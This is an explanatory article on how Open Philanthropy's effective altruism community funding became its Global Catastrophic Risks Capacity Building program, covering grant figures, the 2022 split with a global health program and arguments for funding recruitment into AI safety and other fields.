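# How Open Philanthropy's Effective Altruism Community Funding Became a Program on Catastrophic Risks and AI

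## What was Open Philanthropy's community-growth program?

Open Philanthropy was an American grantmaking organization and, for about a decade, the largest funder of the effective altruism community. One of its programs funded career advisers, conference organizers, student groups, and the hosts of an online forum, which brought people into that community and helped them find useful work. The program was formally called Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism) until 2023, when it became Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building* page later listed more than 1,310 grants worth over $500 million. Here, "Capacity Building team" refers to the program's staff in both periods.

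Before 2019, the program was one man's part-time job. By March 2022 it had a staff of four, who had committed more money in under three months than in all of the previous year.

### Who recommended the grants and who paid

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures. GiveWell, which Elie Hassenfeld and Holden Karnofsky founded in 2007, looks for charities with strong evidence behind them and recommends them to donors. Good Ventures is the foundation that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana, set up in 2011 to give away their fortune in their lifetimes. According to Open Philanthropy, the partnership took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and later shortened it. It became independent of GiveWell in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). On November 18, 2025, it renamed itself Coefficient Giving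 (2025).

Open Philanthropy's staff investigated projects and recommended grants, and another entity paid for them, most often the Good Ventures Foundation. People in the field still usually say that Open Philanthropy "funded" a project. According to Open Philanthropy's *Governance* page, Good Ventures had no employees and relied on Open Philanthropy's staff for research and recommendations. Tuna and Moskovitz provided most of the grant money and also covered Open Philanthropy's running costs. Both sat on the four-member board of the company that employed most of the grant staff, and Tuna chaired it.

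In *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill put Good Ventures' potential assets at $14 billion and its grants at more than $200 million a year. By the time Open Philanthropy was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, it had, by its own count, given over $4 billion in partnership with Good Ventures. Only part of this money went to the effective altruism community. In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Karnofsky listed effective altruism as one of six main areas of grantmaking, along with risks from advanced AI, biosecurity, criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare and scientific research.

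### Effective altruism, longtermism and catastrophic risk

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources. Seventeen people involved in a new organization, the Centre for Effective Altruism, chose the term on December 3, 2011, by what MacAskill, one of the seventeen, calls a democratic process. He defines effective altruism as using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given unit of resources, and then acting on the findings. This definition doesn't specify a cause, so people who buy malaria nets, campaign against cages for hens or do research on AI safety can all belong, though each may think the others have their priorities wrong.

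Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future, partly by preventing existential catastrophe, is a key moral priority. An existential catastrophe would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Longtermists typically believe that people who will live thousands of years from now matter as much as people alive today, and that some present choices could affect them.

A global catastrophic risk (GCR) is a risk of severe, possibly irreversible harm to people worldwide. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* gives the example of a pandemic that collapses the world economy. The funder concentrates on dangers from advanced AI and bioengineering. A person can worry about these dangers without being a longtermist or an effective altruist. If a disaster on that scale is at all likely this century, protecting people alive today is reason enough to prevent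 it. In practice, many of the same people have cared about effective altruism, longtermism and GCRs, which is why one program could serve them under more than one name.

### Direct work, community building and field-building

Direct work means work on a problem itself, such as research or policy. For example, the largest grant Karnofsky reported for AI risk in 2018 provided five years of support to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research center at Georgetown University.

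Community building brings people into effective altruism and keeps them involved. A student who joins a local group through such work may end up working on any cause or none. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $2.5 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism. Its write-up, *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (2017)*, lists the intended uses as new staff, better pay, more help for local groups, bigger conference budgets, and part of the cost of a small-grants scheme.

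Field-building brings people, skills and institutions into one subject, without requiring them to identify as effective altruists. An early example was AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Fundamentals, a course on the risks of advanced AI. Field-building was not clearly separate from community building even at the start, since an effective altruism group, EA Cambridge, ran the course. Since 2023, the funder has used the term "capacity building", which covers both kinds of work.

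### The organizations involved

Five organizations turn up again and again in the program's history.

- The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the EA Global conferences and supports local and student groups.
- 80,000 Hours gives free career advice, aimed at what Open Philanthropy (2017) described as talented young people who want their careers to have social impact.
- Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong, the main online forum of the rationalist community, whose members try to reason more accurately and overlap a good deal with effective altruists. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* page also mentions its shared offices.
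- EA Funds collects donations and makes grants from four funds, for global development, animal welfare, the long-term future and the infrastructure of effective altruism.
- Effective Ventures is a pair of charitable foundations, one British and one American, that served as the legal home of several of these projects.

Effective Ventures causes the most confusion because a grant "to CEA" could formally be a grant to Effective Ventures for CEA's use. CEA and EA Funds were a single project inside Effective Ventures from 2017 to 2020, then separate ones. By 2025 their leaders were planning to leave together under CEA's name, according to *EA Funds and CEA are merging* (2025). 80,000 Hours completed its own departure that year (80,000 Hours, 2025). The team that had been reviving the LessWrong site since 2017 reorganized in 2021 and became Lightcone, with the forum as one of several projects,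 according to *The LessWrong team is now Lightcone Infrastructure*.

### From a part-time job to a team of four

Nick Beckstead, another of the seventeen people who had chosen the term "effective altruism", ran this part of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking part-time until early 2019. He investigated the 2017 grant to CEA and a $1,125,000 grant to 80,000 Hours that year. He was also a trustee of CEA, as the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Announcing grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) stated.

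Open Philanthropy based much of its case for the CEA grant on donations. At the time, CEA ran Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to charities they consider highly effective. These pledges totaled about $1.4 billion, but Open Philanthropy expected only a fraction of this to arrive. Its deliberately low estimate was $150 million in donations that would not have happened without CEA, which had spent less than $5 million in its entire history. In its write-up, Open Philanthropy also credited CEA with attracting valuable people, but gave no figure for this.

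Four years later the emphasis was on people, and on people of a particular kind. When Open Philanthropy recommended $7.5 million to CEA in February 2021, it filed the grant under growing "the community of people doing research on humanity's long-run future", in the words of Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (2021)* page. One shouldn't read too much into the phrase. The funder added that it saw the basic pros and cons of supporting CEA much as it had before. (Anyone who looks up these grants will also find even the 2017 one under the heading "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", a name that did not exist until 2023.)

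Claire Zabel took over from Beckstead in early 2019. Beckstead was by then leading an effort to examine the debatable beliefs behind Open Philanthropy's choice of causes. One was that transformative AI had a real chance of arriving by 2036. Transformative AI means AI that would change civilization at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

That year Open Philanthropy also changed how it set the size of its grants to several of the largest effective altruist organizations. Instead of relying on one program officer's recommendation, it had a small committee of staff and trusted outside advisers read each organization's materials, discuss them, and vote on how to divide a fixed budget. Each grant was the average of the votes. *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* gives the reasons for the change. Staff found it hard to judge the right amounts, and they did not think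 they were providing the oversight they ideally would, given how much of these organizations' funding came from Open Philanthropy. They also believed that individual donors sometimes overestimated how deeply Open Philanthropy had investigated the organizations. The committee set the $7.5 million figure for CEA in 2021. Open Philanthropy disbanded it in February 2022 and passed its role to Zabel's team and to a separate team for effective altruism work in global health and wellbeing.

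Zabel's own team had grown in the meantime. Bastian Stern and Eli Rose joined in 2020, and Asya Bergal in 2021. Their backgrounds were in computer science and startups, philosophy, finance and climate science.

The program aimed to enlarge and support the pool of people able and willing to work on longtermist projects. Other teams carried out or funded the projects themselves. Open Philanthropy's early-2022 hiring page describes the Capacity Building team as sharing the goals of the AI and biosecurity programs while working "at one level of indirection" from them. For example, the biosecurity program might pay a scientist to work on pandemic prevention, while the Capacity Building team might fund the career adviser who first suggested the subject to her. The same page cites survey-based estimates that only 2,000 to 3,000 people worldwide would have called themselves significantly engaged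 with effective altruism, a number the team wanted to be "far larger".

The team thus belonged to the effective altruism community and also used it as a means to its goals. It supported effective altruists and rationalists because it believed they had done much of the existing thinking and work on longtermist problems. In a March post on the team's work, Claire Zabel (2022) added that it sometimes paid for projects with other aims when it thought they were valuable enough for building the movement. She noted that the funder and the people doing the work might then have different motives. For example, an organizer who cared most about global poverty could be running a student group with money meant to produce AI safety researchers.

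### How much money it committed

The same post gives the program's commitments for each year:

| Period | Funds committed |
|---|---|
| 2019 | about $17 million |
| 2020 | about $26 million |
| 2021 | about $60 million |
| 2022, to March | more than $65 million |

The total grew by about half in 2020 and more than doubled in 2021. The totals count money committed each year, which can differ from money spent that year because one grant can cover several years. Lightcone's $4.5 million grant, for example, was for two years.

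Zabel attached several warnings to the 2022 figure, which needs the most care. Some important details of the grants were still undecided. A few unusually large grants made up part of the total, although grants once considered exceptionally large were becoming more common. She was unsure what the full year would look like. A relatively small share was for regranting, in which the recipient passes the money on to others. That money had not yet reached its final recipients, and another organization might later report it as its own giving, so adding up different funders' totals could count it twice.

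Zabel did not name the outliers, but the grants to CEA show how large a single item could become. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism* grants list includes $2.5 million in general support for 2017, $7.5 million for 2021 and $26 million for 2022. The 2022 amount alone matches everything the program committed in 2020.

Zabel's more basic reservation was about counting money at all. Even among grants that cleared the funding bar, the lowest expected impact per dollar a funder will accept, she thought the best tenth did at least ten times as much good per dollar as the worst tenth. If that is right, spending another $10 million on grants like the worst ones achieves no more than spending $1 million on grants like the best, yet adds ten times as much to the yearly total. A program could therefore double its giving and accomplish only slightly more. Zabel gave no measurement to support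 her tenfold estimate, but the same problem would arise with a much smaller gap. She published the totals anyway, partly because they were easy to report and partly because she thought they mostly tracked growth in projects worth funding.

Zabel expected them to keep rising. In March 2022 the team was advertising four kinds of job, and she hoped that with enough strong grantmakers it could double its giving several more times.

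## Why was community funding split between longtermism and global health in 2022?

The Capacity Building team funded effective altruist groups and organizations, but judged them by their expected effect on the long-run future. A project could be excellent at helping poor people or farm animals alive today and still fall short. On February 22, 2022, Open Philanthropy announced a second program for such projects. Zachary Robinson (2022), in *New Grantmaking Program*, wrote that many projects in the community did not fit the existing program's longtermist focus but did meet the funding bar for global health and wellbeing. Global health and wellbeing was Open Philanthropy's name for its work on global health and development, farm animal welfare, foreign aid policy, South Asian air quality and scientific research.

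Open Philanthropy had already made a few such grants. One went to Charity Entrepreneurship to help start new animal welfare charities, and another to Founders Pledge, which encourages entrepreneurs to donate. Robinson was looking for a program officer who could make many more, develop a strategy, and check how the recipients were doing. The officer would have at least $10 million for the first year, and possibly much more later if there were enough good opportunities. Robinson added that longtermist community projects would not lose any funding.

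The word "split" is therefore slightly misleading, because Open Philanthropy kept its longtermist program and added a much smaller one rather than dividing an existing budget. By March 2022, the longtermist program had already committed more than six times the new program's full-year budget. In February 2022, Open Philanthropy did divide the work of its disbanded committee on grant sizes between the two teams.

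Open Philanthropy also posted the announcement on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, where one commenter welcomed community building that was broader than longtermism. The commenter expected it to make the community much healthier, even from a longtermist point of view.

### How two programs judge one grant

Each program has its own funding bar. Global health grantmakers count the good a grant would do for people and animals, and longtermist grantmakers count what it would do for the long-run future. With separate bars, neither program has to make the extremely hard comparison between saving a child from malaria and very slightly lowering the chance of human extinction.

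The arrangement works well when one kind of benefit is enough to justify the whole grant. Founders Pledge raises money for charities in many areas, including longtermist ones, but Robinson noted that its effect on global health and wellbeing charities alone made it a strong opportunity.

A general-purpose group is a harder case. Suppose an effective altruism group in some city asks for $100,000. It holds talks and dinners for anyone interested. Some of its members go on to donate to malaria charities or join animal welfare organizations, while others work on preventing pandemics or on AI safety. The global health grantmakers estimate that they would have to spend $70,000 on their own weakest acceptable grants to do as much good, by their measure, as the group does. The longtermist grantmakers do the same calculation with their own measure and grants, and get $60,000.

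Both programs now turn the group down, because it offers one of them 70 cents of value per dollar and the other 60 cents. Yet together they would have received $130,000 of value for $100,000.

If the programs share the cost, they can add the two figures without making the comparison between malaria and extinction that they were avoiding. For example, if the global health program pays $54,000 and the longtermist program pays $46,000, each gets about $1.30 of value, by its own measure, for every dollar it spends. Other divisions would work too, as long as the global health program pays no more than $70,000 and the longtermist program pays no more than $60,000.

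Robinson said the two programs would operate independently but could co-fund a grant when there was "a strong case for impact" under both frameworks. He did not specify whether each program would judge only its own share of the cost or the entire grant. The city group would get its money if each program only had to find its own share worth paying. If the entire grant had to clear each program's bar, the group would still fail, and co-funding would help only projects that either program would have been willing to fund alone.

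Even if the two programs share costs, they may not fully fund a group whose benefits exceed its cost. Suppose the group is instead worth $45,000 to the global health program and $40,000 to the longtermist one, and produces another $30,000 of benefits that neither counts, perhaps because some members take up a cause outside both portfolios. The total is $115,000, which is more than the group costs. But the two programs together have reason to pay at most $85,000, which is less than the group costs.

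Or suppose that the group is worth $120,000 to the longtermist program and $40,000 to the global health program. The longtermist program would be willing to pay the whole bill, so the global health program can get its $40,000 of benefits for free. The group survives, but its organizers now have a reason to favor events that their only funder values, for example by replacing a talk on malaria with one on AI.

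### What the second program paid for

Open Philanthropy had found its program officer by July. *Incoming Program Officer for Effective Altruism Community Growth (Global Health and Wellbeing)* (Robinson, 2022) introduced James Snowden, who had spent more than five years at GiveWell, led its work on policy and advocacy, and previously worked at CEA. Robinson listed possible interests, beginning with building engagement with effective altruism in more countries, then encouraging donations, starting new charities and helping people choose careers.

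The program put most of its money into raising donations. Open Philanthropy later listed five possible strategies on the program's page, *Effective Altruism (Global Health and Wellbeing)*, and noted that it had so far concentrated on fundraising, careers and new charities. The fifth strategy on the list was general infrastructure for people practicing effective altruism.

Snowden's first grant, in 2022, supported Effektiv Spenden, which raises money for effective charities in Germany. By March 2025 the program had recommended 37 grants worth $28 million, according to Basnak and Snowden (2025), in *Updates on Open Philanthropy's Effective Giving & Careers Program*. They divided the money as follows:

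| Purpose | Approximate amount | Share | Example of a recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising donations for effective charities | $20 million | 71% | Giving What We Can |
| Helping people into higher-impact careers | $3.5 million | 13% | High Impact Professionals |
| Starting new charities | $3 million | 10% | Ambitious Impact, formerly Charity Entrepreneurship |
| Research on giving and careers | $1.5 million | 6% | Rethink Priorities |

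By then the program was called Effective Giving & Careers. It had dropped "effective altruism" from its name, as the longtermist program had in 2023. Melanie Basnak had run Effective Giving & Careers day to day since May 2024, under Snowden's oversight.

Basnak and Snowden gave two reasons for concentrating on fundraising: global health charities could put far more money to good use than Open Philanthropy and other donors were providing, and the results were fairly easy to assess. Their grantees raised about $430 million in 2023 and 2024. Grantmakers credited the program with about $160 million, after reducing the total to account for donations to charities less effective than GiveWell's top picks and for money that donors would probably have given anyway.

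These adjustments can make an impressive fundraiser look doubtful. Imagine an organization that spends $100,000 and raises $1 million. If donors would have given half of that to equally good charities anyway, and the money goes to charities half as effective as GiveWell's best, the adjusted total is $250,000, and the return falls from ten to one to 2.5 to one. Basnak and Snowden put the average for their real portfolio at about six to one after adjustment. That figure depends on guesses about what donors would otherwise have done. The methods for making such guesses vary a great deal, as Basnak (2025) found in *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Giving RFP* when 40 organizations answered the program's first open call for fundraising proposals.

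Eleven of the 40 received a total of $1,565,333. The largest grant, $300,000, went to High Impact Athletes for a partnership in which entrants to a fitness competition get cheaper tickets if they raise money for charity. A pilot in Turkey, Etkili Bağış, got $20,000. Basnak also listed $257,000 for Effective Altruism Australia and $17,500 for Effective Altruism New Zealand. The Australian grant was for a director of the organization's effective giving work and for shared operations staff. A national effective altruism group could thus get global health money for the part of its work that raises donations, but it would be harder to justify funding any talks or dinners for newcomers on those grounds.

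Clearing the bar also did not guarantee funding. The program's usual budget was still $10 million a year in 2025, although it had received some extra money for that year. Basnak and Snowden expected renewals to take about 65% of future funding, leaving around $3.5 million a year for new grants. They had already found more than $10 million of opportunities that they considered high-impact but did not expect to be able to fund. They thought most of their existing grantees would have to shrink or close without the program.

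### The question from New York

Open Philanthropy's reasons for the split were not clear to everyone in the community. In 2023 Bastian Stern of the longtermist program published *Update on cause area focus working group*, a report on discussions about how the movement should recruit. In the comments, an organizer at EA NYC, the New York City group, asked whether any information existed on why Open Philanthropy had originally divided community funding between longtermism and global health. The organizer had the impression that the decision had "extreme shaping effects" on community building, possibly greater than those of any other structural decision in effective altruism.

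The thread contains no answer from Open Philanthropy's staff. Robinson's announcement from the year before explains that Open Philanthropy wanted a second program because the longtermist one was passing over projects that cleared the global health bar, and finding more of them would take a dedicated grantmaker. Robinson did not explain why the funder preferred two teams with separate standards to one team that could count all the benefits of a general group. The gap seems to have bothered some insiders too, since five of eight members favored a third program for effective altruism as such in the working group's anonymous survey.

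The organizer gave no figures for the "extreme" effects, but some are available from the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH), which added up grants by the movement's funders from 2021 to 2023. In a category that combined general community building, events, shared offices, student outreach and similar work, longtermist funding came to $153 million and global health and development funding to $3 million, a ratio of about fifty to one. This ratio somewhat overstates the imbalance, because CEARCH counted animal welfare and projects spanning several causes separately. Open Philanthropy was by far the largest funder in the data.

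It is hard to blame this on the events of February 2022. CEARCH's figures begin in 2021, when the longtermist program already existed and the global health one did not, so adding the second program made community funding a little more balanced. The organizer's complaint is more persuasive if the alternative is a single program that valued effective altruism groups for everything they do. Such a program might have supported quite different groups, though the size of the difference is unknowable.

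The two fields' different needs may also explain some of the gap. Basnak and Snowden believed that a lack of money held back global health work more than a lack of people did, and that catastrophic-risk work was closer to the reverse. If they were right, a global health funder should prefer a good fundraiser to a good recruiter, and would probably spend little on general community building even with a larger budget. CEARCH also reported that different parts of Open Philanthropy had "massive differences" in their willingness to pay. Whatever the reasons, someone running a general group could find far more money for recruiting people to work on catastrophic risks than to work on poverty.

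Basnak and Snowden wrote that as the movement turned toward catastrophic risks, some of its members who worked on global health or effective giving had complained of feeling undervalued. The program responded by paying for separate spaces, such as an annual event for leaders of fundraising organizations. Basnak and Snowden attributed the problem to the movement's change of focus and did not mention how Open Philanthropy had divided its grantmaking.

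### Expansion in 2026

Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger* (March 2026) announced nearly three times as much funding for the smaller program that year as in earlier years, thanks to extra allocations and money carried over. That comes to almost $30 million if the comparison is with the usual $10 million. The team planned two to four open calls, longer grants for its best performers and support for new organizations, including fundraisers in richer Asian countries and career programs for experienced professionals. It hoped that within three to five years its grantees would direct more than $500 million a year to cost-effective causes, up from about $300 million in 2025, and prompt at least 1,000 career changes a year.

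Much of the first new money went to careers, long a minor part of the program. The team had expected to award about $5 million through its first open call for career organizations, but it awarded $13,075,301 to 28 of them, according to Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (August 2026). That is almost four times what the program had spent on careers from its launch to March 2025. The staff had also seen only a 25% chance of getting more than 40 applications, and they received 474. Many of the strongest applications came from outside the effective altruism network, and most of the money went to fellowships and job placements. By number of grants, though, career advisers affiliated with effective altruism in Sweden, France, Israel, Norway, Estonia and Poland were among the most common recipients.

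Thirteen of the 28 grants were cause-neutral, meaning they helped people move into any of the funder's priority areas. Other Coefficient Giving funds expected to support up to 16 more applicants. Like the invented city group, the cause-neutral projects benefit several causes. Coefficient Giving assessed the affiliated career programs by the number of high-impact career changes they could produce for their cost, so a move into malaria work and a move into AI safety count toward the same total. Someone then has to decide how much each move is worth, and in March the team still listed the value of different types of career shift among its open questions.

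## Why did the funder think recruiting people was a good use of money?

By 2022 the Capacity Building team believed that longtermist projects lacked suitable people more than money. If so, paying to turn a capable student into a biosecurity researcher could do more good than offering the same money to researchers who already had jobs. The argument also depends on programs being able to change what people do with their careers, and on each changed career supplying many years of work.

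### Were people scarcer than money?

Benjamin Todd's *Is effective altruism growing?* (80,000 Hours, 2021) gave rough estimates for the first claim. It estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism, which had about 7,400 active members. Committed funding had grown by about 37% a year since 2015, while membership had grown by about 14% in the latest year. Donors were giving away only about 1% of the committed money each year.

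Todd illustrated the resulting "funding overhang" with round numbers. Suppose donors hold $50 billion and can spend 2% of it, or $1 billion, every year without running out. If they employ 30% of 7,500 people at $100,000 each, they spend $225 million and have $775 million left over. The same calculation for 2015, with $10 billion and 2,500 people, leaves $125 million.

More than a third of the $46 billion belonged to the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. Todd had warned that its value could easily fall by 80%. Without FTX the total is about $30 billion, which on Todd's assumptions is still enough to employ more than twice as many people as the movement had to offer, so the collapse weakened the claim but didn't overturn it. More fundamentally, donors can also hire people from outside the movement, as Todd acknowledged, so the shortage is serious only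 if some of the best projects need people who share the movement's way of thinking.

In Claire Zabel's experience, a lack of the kind of people the funder hoped to recruit was holding back most of the relevant longtermist projects. She also thought the team's grants were changing careers. In the team's 2023 survey, 60% of respondents named a program it was funding among their top four influences.

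### The multiplier argument

The third claim is the basis of what people in the field call the multiplier argument. The version in Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) compares spending a little time on direct work with spending it on getting an equally talented friend into direct work for life. The second option nearly doubles your lifetime impact.

Suppose a researcher can spend the next year on her own research or on trying to recruit a student. Recruiting is better if

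*p* × *c* × *R* > *D*

*D* is the value of her own year of direct work, and *p* is the probability that the student takes up such work. *R* is the value of everything he then does in the field, and *c* is the counterfactual share, the fraction of *R* that would not have come about without her.

If a year of her own research is worth 1, and the student would work for 20 years and be 80% as productive as she is, *R* is 20 × 0.8 = 16. If there is a 60% chance that he would have entered the field without her, *c* is 0.4. With a 50% chance of recruiting him, recruiting is worth 0.5 × 0.4 × 16 = 3.2, more than three times as much as her year of research.

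Now suppose the student has been reading about the subject for months, and he would have entered the field two years later anyway. She is responsible for two of his 20 years, so *c* falls to 0.1. If he is also only half as productive as she is, *R* is 10, and her year of recruiting is worth 0.5 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.5, or half a year of her own work.

The good a recruit would have done by staying in their old job must also be subtracted from *R*. One of Bergal's readers asked why someone with a decade of experience feeding the homeless should move to AI safety.

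A funder can use the same inequality, with *D* as what a grant would achieve if it paid for direct work. When the good researchers already have funding, another $200,000 for research may add very little, so recruiting looks better even if its success rate is modest.

The counterfactual share is the hardest of these numbers to know. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* gives the example of BlueDot Impact, whose courses on AI safety have reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now have full-time jobs in the field. If the courses made each of those 1,000 people 10% more likely to join, BlueDot's seven staff have produced the equivalent of almost 100 careers, or about 14 each. But the 10% is an assumption, and at 1% the total would be ten careers, which is respectable for a team of seven but not obviously better than seven good researchers. 80,000 Hours also does this kind of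 work, mostly with Coefficient Giving's money.

Matt Wage made an older, bolder version of the argument in an essay for the 80,000 Hours blog. He guessed that most people could recruit someone at least as effective as themselves in under two years. If so, a person who spent two years recruiting and then did nothing altruistic again would do as much good as one who did nothing for two years and then spent a lifetime doing good. Wage concluded that the next few years of a person's life might matter more than all the rest, an idea he called the haste consideration.

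This reasoning soon leads to conclusions that are hard to believe. Reducing Suffering's *The Haste Consideration, Revisited* gives the example of a movement that grows by 50% a year. A year of work for it in 1975 would then be worth 58 times as much as a year in 1985, and almost 200,000 times as much as a year in 2005.

Growth slows in real movements, so early recruiting mostly helps them reach their full size sooner. In *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong*, Ryan Carey put effective altruism's growth at over 50% a year around 2010 and about 10% in 2018–2020. He also found that it was much easier to recruit his best friends than anyone he met later, and that recruits often kept their old priorities when the movement's leaders changed theirs. He thought a month of full-time recruiting might be enough for some students.

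A commenter replied that changing priorities can be an argument for recruiting. A year of recruiting in 2015 might have produced two years of other people's work. If by 2020 the recruiter thought a different cause was ten times as important, and only a quarter of the recruits followed, they would still add six months of work on the better cause, worth five years on the old one. Carey said this had changed his thinking a lot, though he still considered recruiting a poor way to prepare for changes of mind. For a funder that was about to shift toward AI safety, the value of recruiting depended heavily on how many recruits would follow.

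### From cost-effectiveness to time-effectiveness

In her first years in the job, Zabel spent much of her time assessing whether projects cleared the funding bar. By March 2022 she thought this was often a poor use of the team's time. She knew the main grantees well, and evaluating one for the fifth time taught her much less than the first time had. Far more longtermist money was also available, which lowered the bar. Most of the projects she knew were now well above it, so further scrutiny was unlikely to change her decisions.

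She therefore began to prioritize time-effectiveness, or impact per hour of scarce skilled labor, over impact per dollar. She counted the hours of her own team and of committed people at the organizations it funded.

Two invented grants show how the change can reverse a ranking:

| | Career advising | Scholarships |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Scarce hours | 2,000 | 200 |
| Career changes | 10 | 5 |
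| Dollars per career change | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Hours per career change | 200 | 40 |

Advising produces ten times as many career changes per dollar as scholarships do, but scholarships produce five times as many per hour. A funder with $5 million and only 2,000 hours could get ten career changes from advising or 50 from scholarships.

Zabel wrote that the team would ideally have a trusted exchange rate between hours and dollars, so that it could add up the two costs. In this example, advising costs less overall than scholarships only if a scarce hour is worth less than about $560. Zabel had no such rate and called time-effectiveness a heuristic.

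She compared 80,000 Hours' advisers with the team's scholarships. Advising took a moderate amount of money and a lot of the advisers' time for each career change, while scholarships took a lot of money and a moderate amount of the team's time, and involved no adviser. The same reasoning favored open calls, in which people apply for a defined kind of support. By then the team had calls for outreach projects, new university courses, early-career funding and undergraduate scholarships.

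Zabel thought at least many of the scholarships also passed a test of impact per dollar, although one reader had concluded that they would have failed it. Advising had more impact per dollar, but 80,000 Hours could not expand it enough to use all the money available. The new measure mostly changed what the team worked on and how it judged itself, and had less effect on which grants it would approve.

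Close evaluation does especially badly on this measure when a grant is near the bar. These grants take the most time because they are the hardest to decide on, yet almost by definition it makes little difference whether they are funded. Zabel thought grantmakers should more often consider what else they could do, such as starting a program or helping a promising grantee.

It's less clear how this fits with Zabel's estimate of a tenfold gap between the team's best and worst grants. With a gap that wide, finding and expanding the best grants could be worth many hours. Her argument is a reason not to deliberate for long over whether to approve a grant, but it doesn't show that learning which grants succeeded is a waste of time, and she did want the team to do more research on the field.

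### Zabel's mistakes and worries

Zabel thought she had made the change too slowly. She had asked grantees for too much information for too long, and had not argued hard enough for promising projects with little evidence behind them. She thought this was partly because she worried about her reputation if they went badly. She also regretted taking on too many projects at once and not hiring more people sooner.

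Her first worry about the future was measurability bias, the temptation to favor grants with impressive numbers or famous names. It could lead the team to fund very large numbers of people or very popular videos, when on reflection she leaned slightly toward more targeted help for exceptionally promising people. She expected the problem to get worse as the team grew and she had to rely more on metrics. Judging grants by time-effectiveness arguably adds to the bias, because a program that spends a lot of money on many people with little staff time is the kind that produces impressive numbers.

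She also worried about motivated reasoning. People at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group known for its pessimism, had told her that transformative AI would very probably not share human goals and that most research on the problem had little hope of success. When she examined their arguments, much of what they said made sense to her, but it frightened her, and she noticed herself flinching away from it. If they were right, people in her position could do much less good, which gave her a reason to want them to be wrong. She thought it was often sensible to plan for futures where one can make a difference. But a funder that does this may overlook difficult ways to help in the worse futures, or do harm in them without noticing.

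Many new community projects were starting, and Zabel said she would be a lot more pessimistic about much of the team's work if growth didn't pick up within a year or two.

### Grantmakers as the bottleneck

By this account, grantmakers were themselves among the people in shortest supply. In 2022 Zabel wrote that the number of grantmakers was limiting how much money the team could direct. Four years later the complaint was the same, though there was far more money to give. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, Coefficient Giving gave over $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and planned to give over $1 billion in 2026. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director there, expected a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in their first year. Without that hire, he said, the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

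The Capacity Building team grew from four people in early 2022 to 11 in March 2026, when Bergal said it had given over $150 million in 2025. That is about $14 million per person, compared with $15 million in 2021. Staff and giving thus grew at about the same rate, as one would expect if the number of grantmakers limited how much the team could give.

However, the shortage is partly the funders' own choice. 80,000 Hours explains that funders struggle to hire because they have high standards for whom they will trust with millions of dollars. Zabel's regret about hiring too cautiously suggests that these standards can be too high, although lowering them could lead to harmful grants.

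### Bergal's version in 2026

Zabel had written about longtermist work in general, whereas Bergal focused on AI and asked for people as well as money. She thought many of the latest hires at large AI safety organizations could found capacity-building organizations or join them early, and would have more impact if they did. Her examples of the large organizations included the research groups Apollo, Redwood and METR, the British government's AI Security Institute, and Anthropic's safety teams.

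Bergal had made a similar move. In 2021 she split her time between grants for technical research and grants for capacity building, and came to think the capacity-building team had several times the impact, perhaps ten times. By 2026 she thought technical grantmaking had much better opportunities than before. She acknowledged that she had no rigorous way to compare direct work with capacity building and was relying on intuition.

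Hiring patterns offer some support. According to 80,000 Hours, two field-building organizations, Kairos and Constellation, estimated that programs would train about 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026 but only around 300 fellows for other kinds of work. One round of a policy fellowship at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy drew thousands of applications, but a job helping to run the fellowship drew only a few qualified applicants.

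Bergal also asked colleagues for their views. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, agreed that people who could found a good capacity-building organization should strongly consider it, but did not know how many could. He thought it very unclear whether Redwood, which does research itself, had produced more good research than MATS, a program that trains new researchers. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, wanted people in direct work to spend more time on capacity building, which they could do without leaving that work.

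Moving into this work is also risky for the person who does it. A reader of the EA Forum copy of Bergal's post suggested that her team insure the people it wanted to encourage. The team would promise them $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years if they tried, failed and could not find another decent job.

### Direct work, weaker recruits and short timelines

Greenblatt's point suggests that *D* in the inequality should include the value of the recruits that good direct work brings in. Zabel had already concluded that high-quality direct work could attract people as effectively as community building. A new research idea creates questions for others to work on, a new organization creates jobs, and both show newcomers that progress is possible. In the first invented case, recruiting was worth 3.2 and a year of research 1. If the research also inspired others to do work worth 2.5, its total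 value would be 3.5, and the researcher should not switch to recruiting.

New recruits may also be less productive than earlier ones. In the LessWrong discussion of Bergal's post, one commenter guessed that half of those starting in AI safety over the next year would always be worse at research than the best AI systems, and expected AI to outperform top human experts by 2028. Another replied that very little of the good done by people in AI safety comes from their research, and that most of it comes from helping others understand the situation. The first commenter accepted that the objection was much weaker for policy and communications, but said that beginners who can't help with research will struggle to find mentors. If the objection is right, it is more a reason to recruit different people than to stop recruiting.

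Short timelines weaken the case for recruiting even excellent people. Toby Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project in 2014, argued that efforts to grow a field are most valuable early on, and recommended giving them more attention over the following decade, which has now passed. When a reader asked about short timelines, Bergal answered that many people, including some university students, start doing useful work within a year of getting involved. She conceded that timelines counted somewhat against work with high-school students, which Zabel had planned to expand in 2022.

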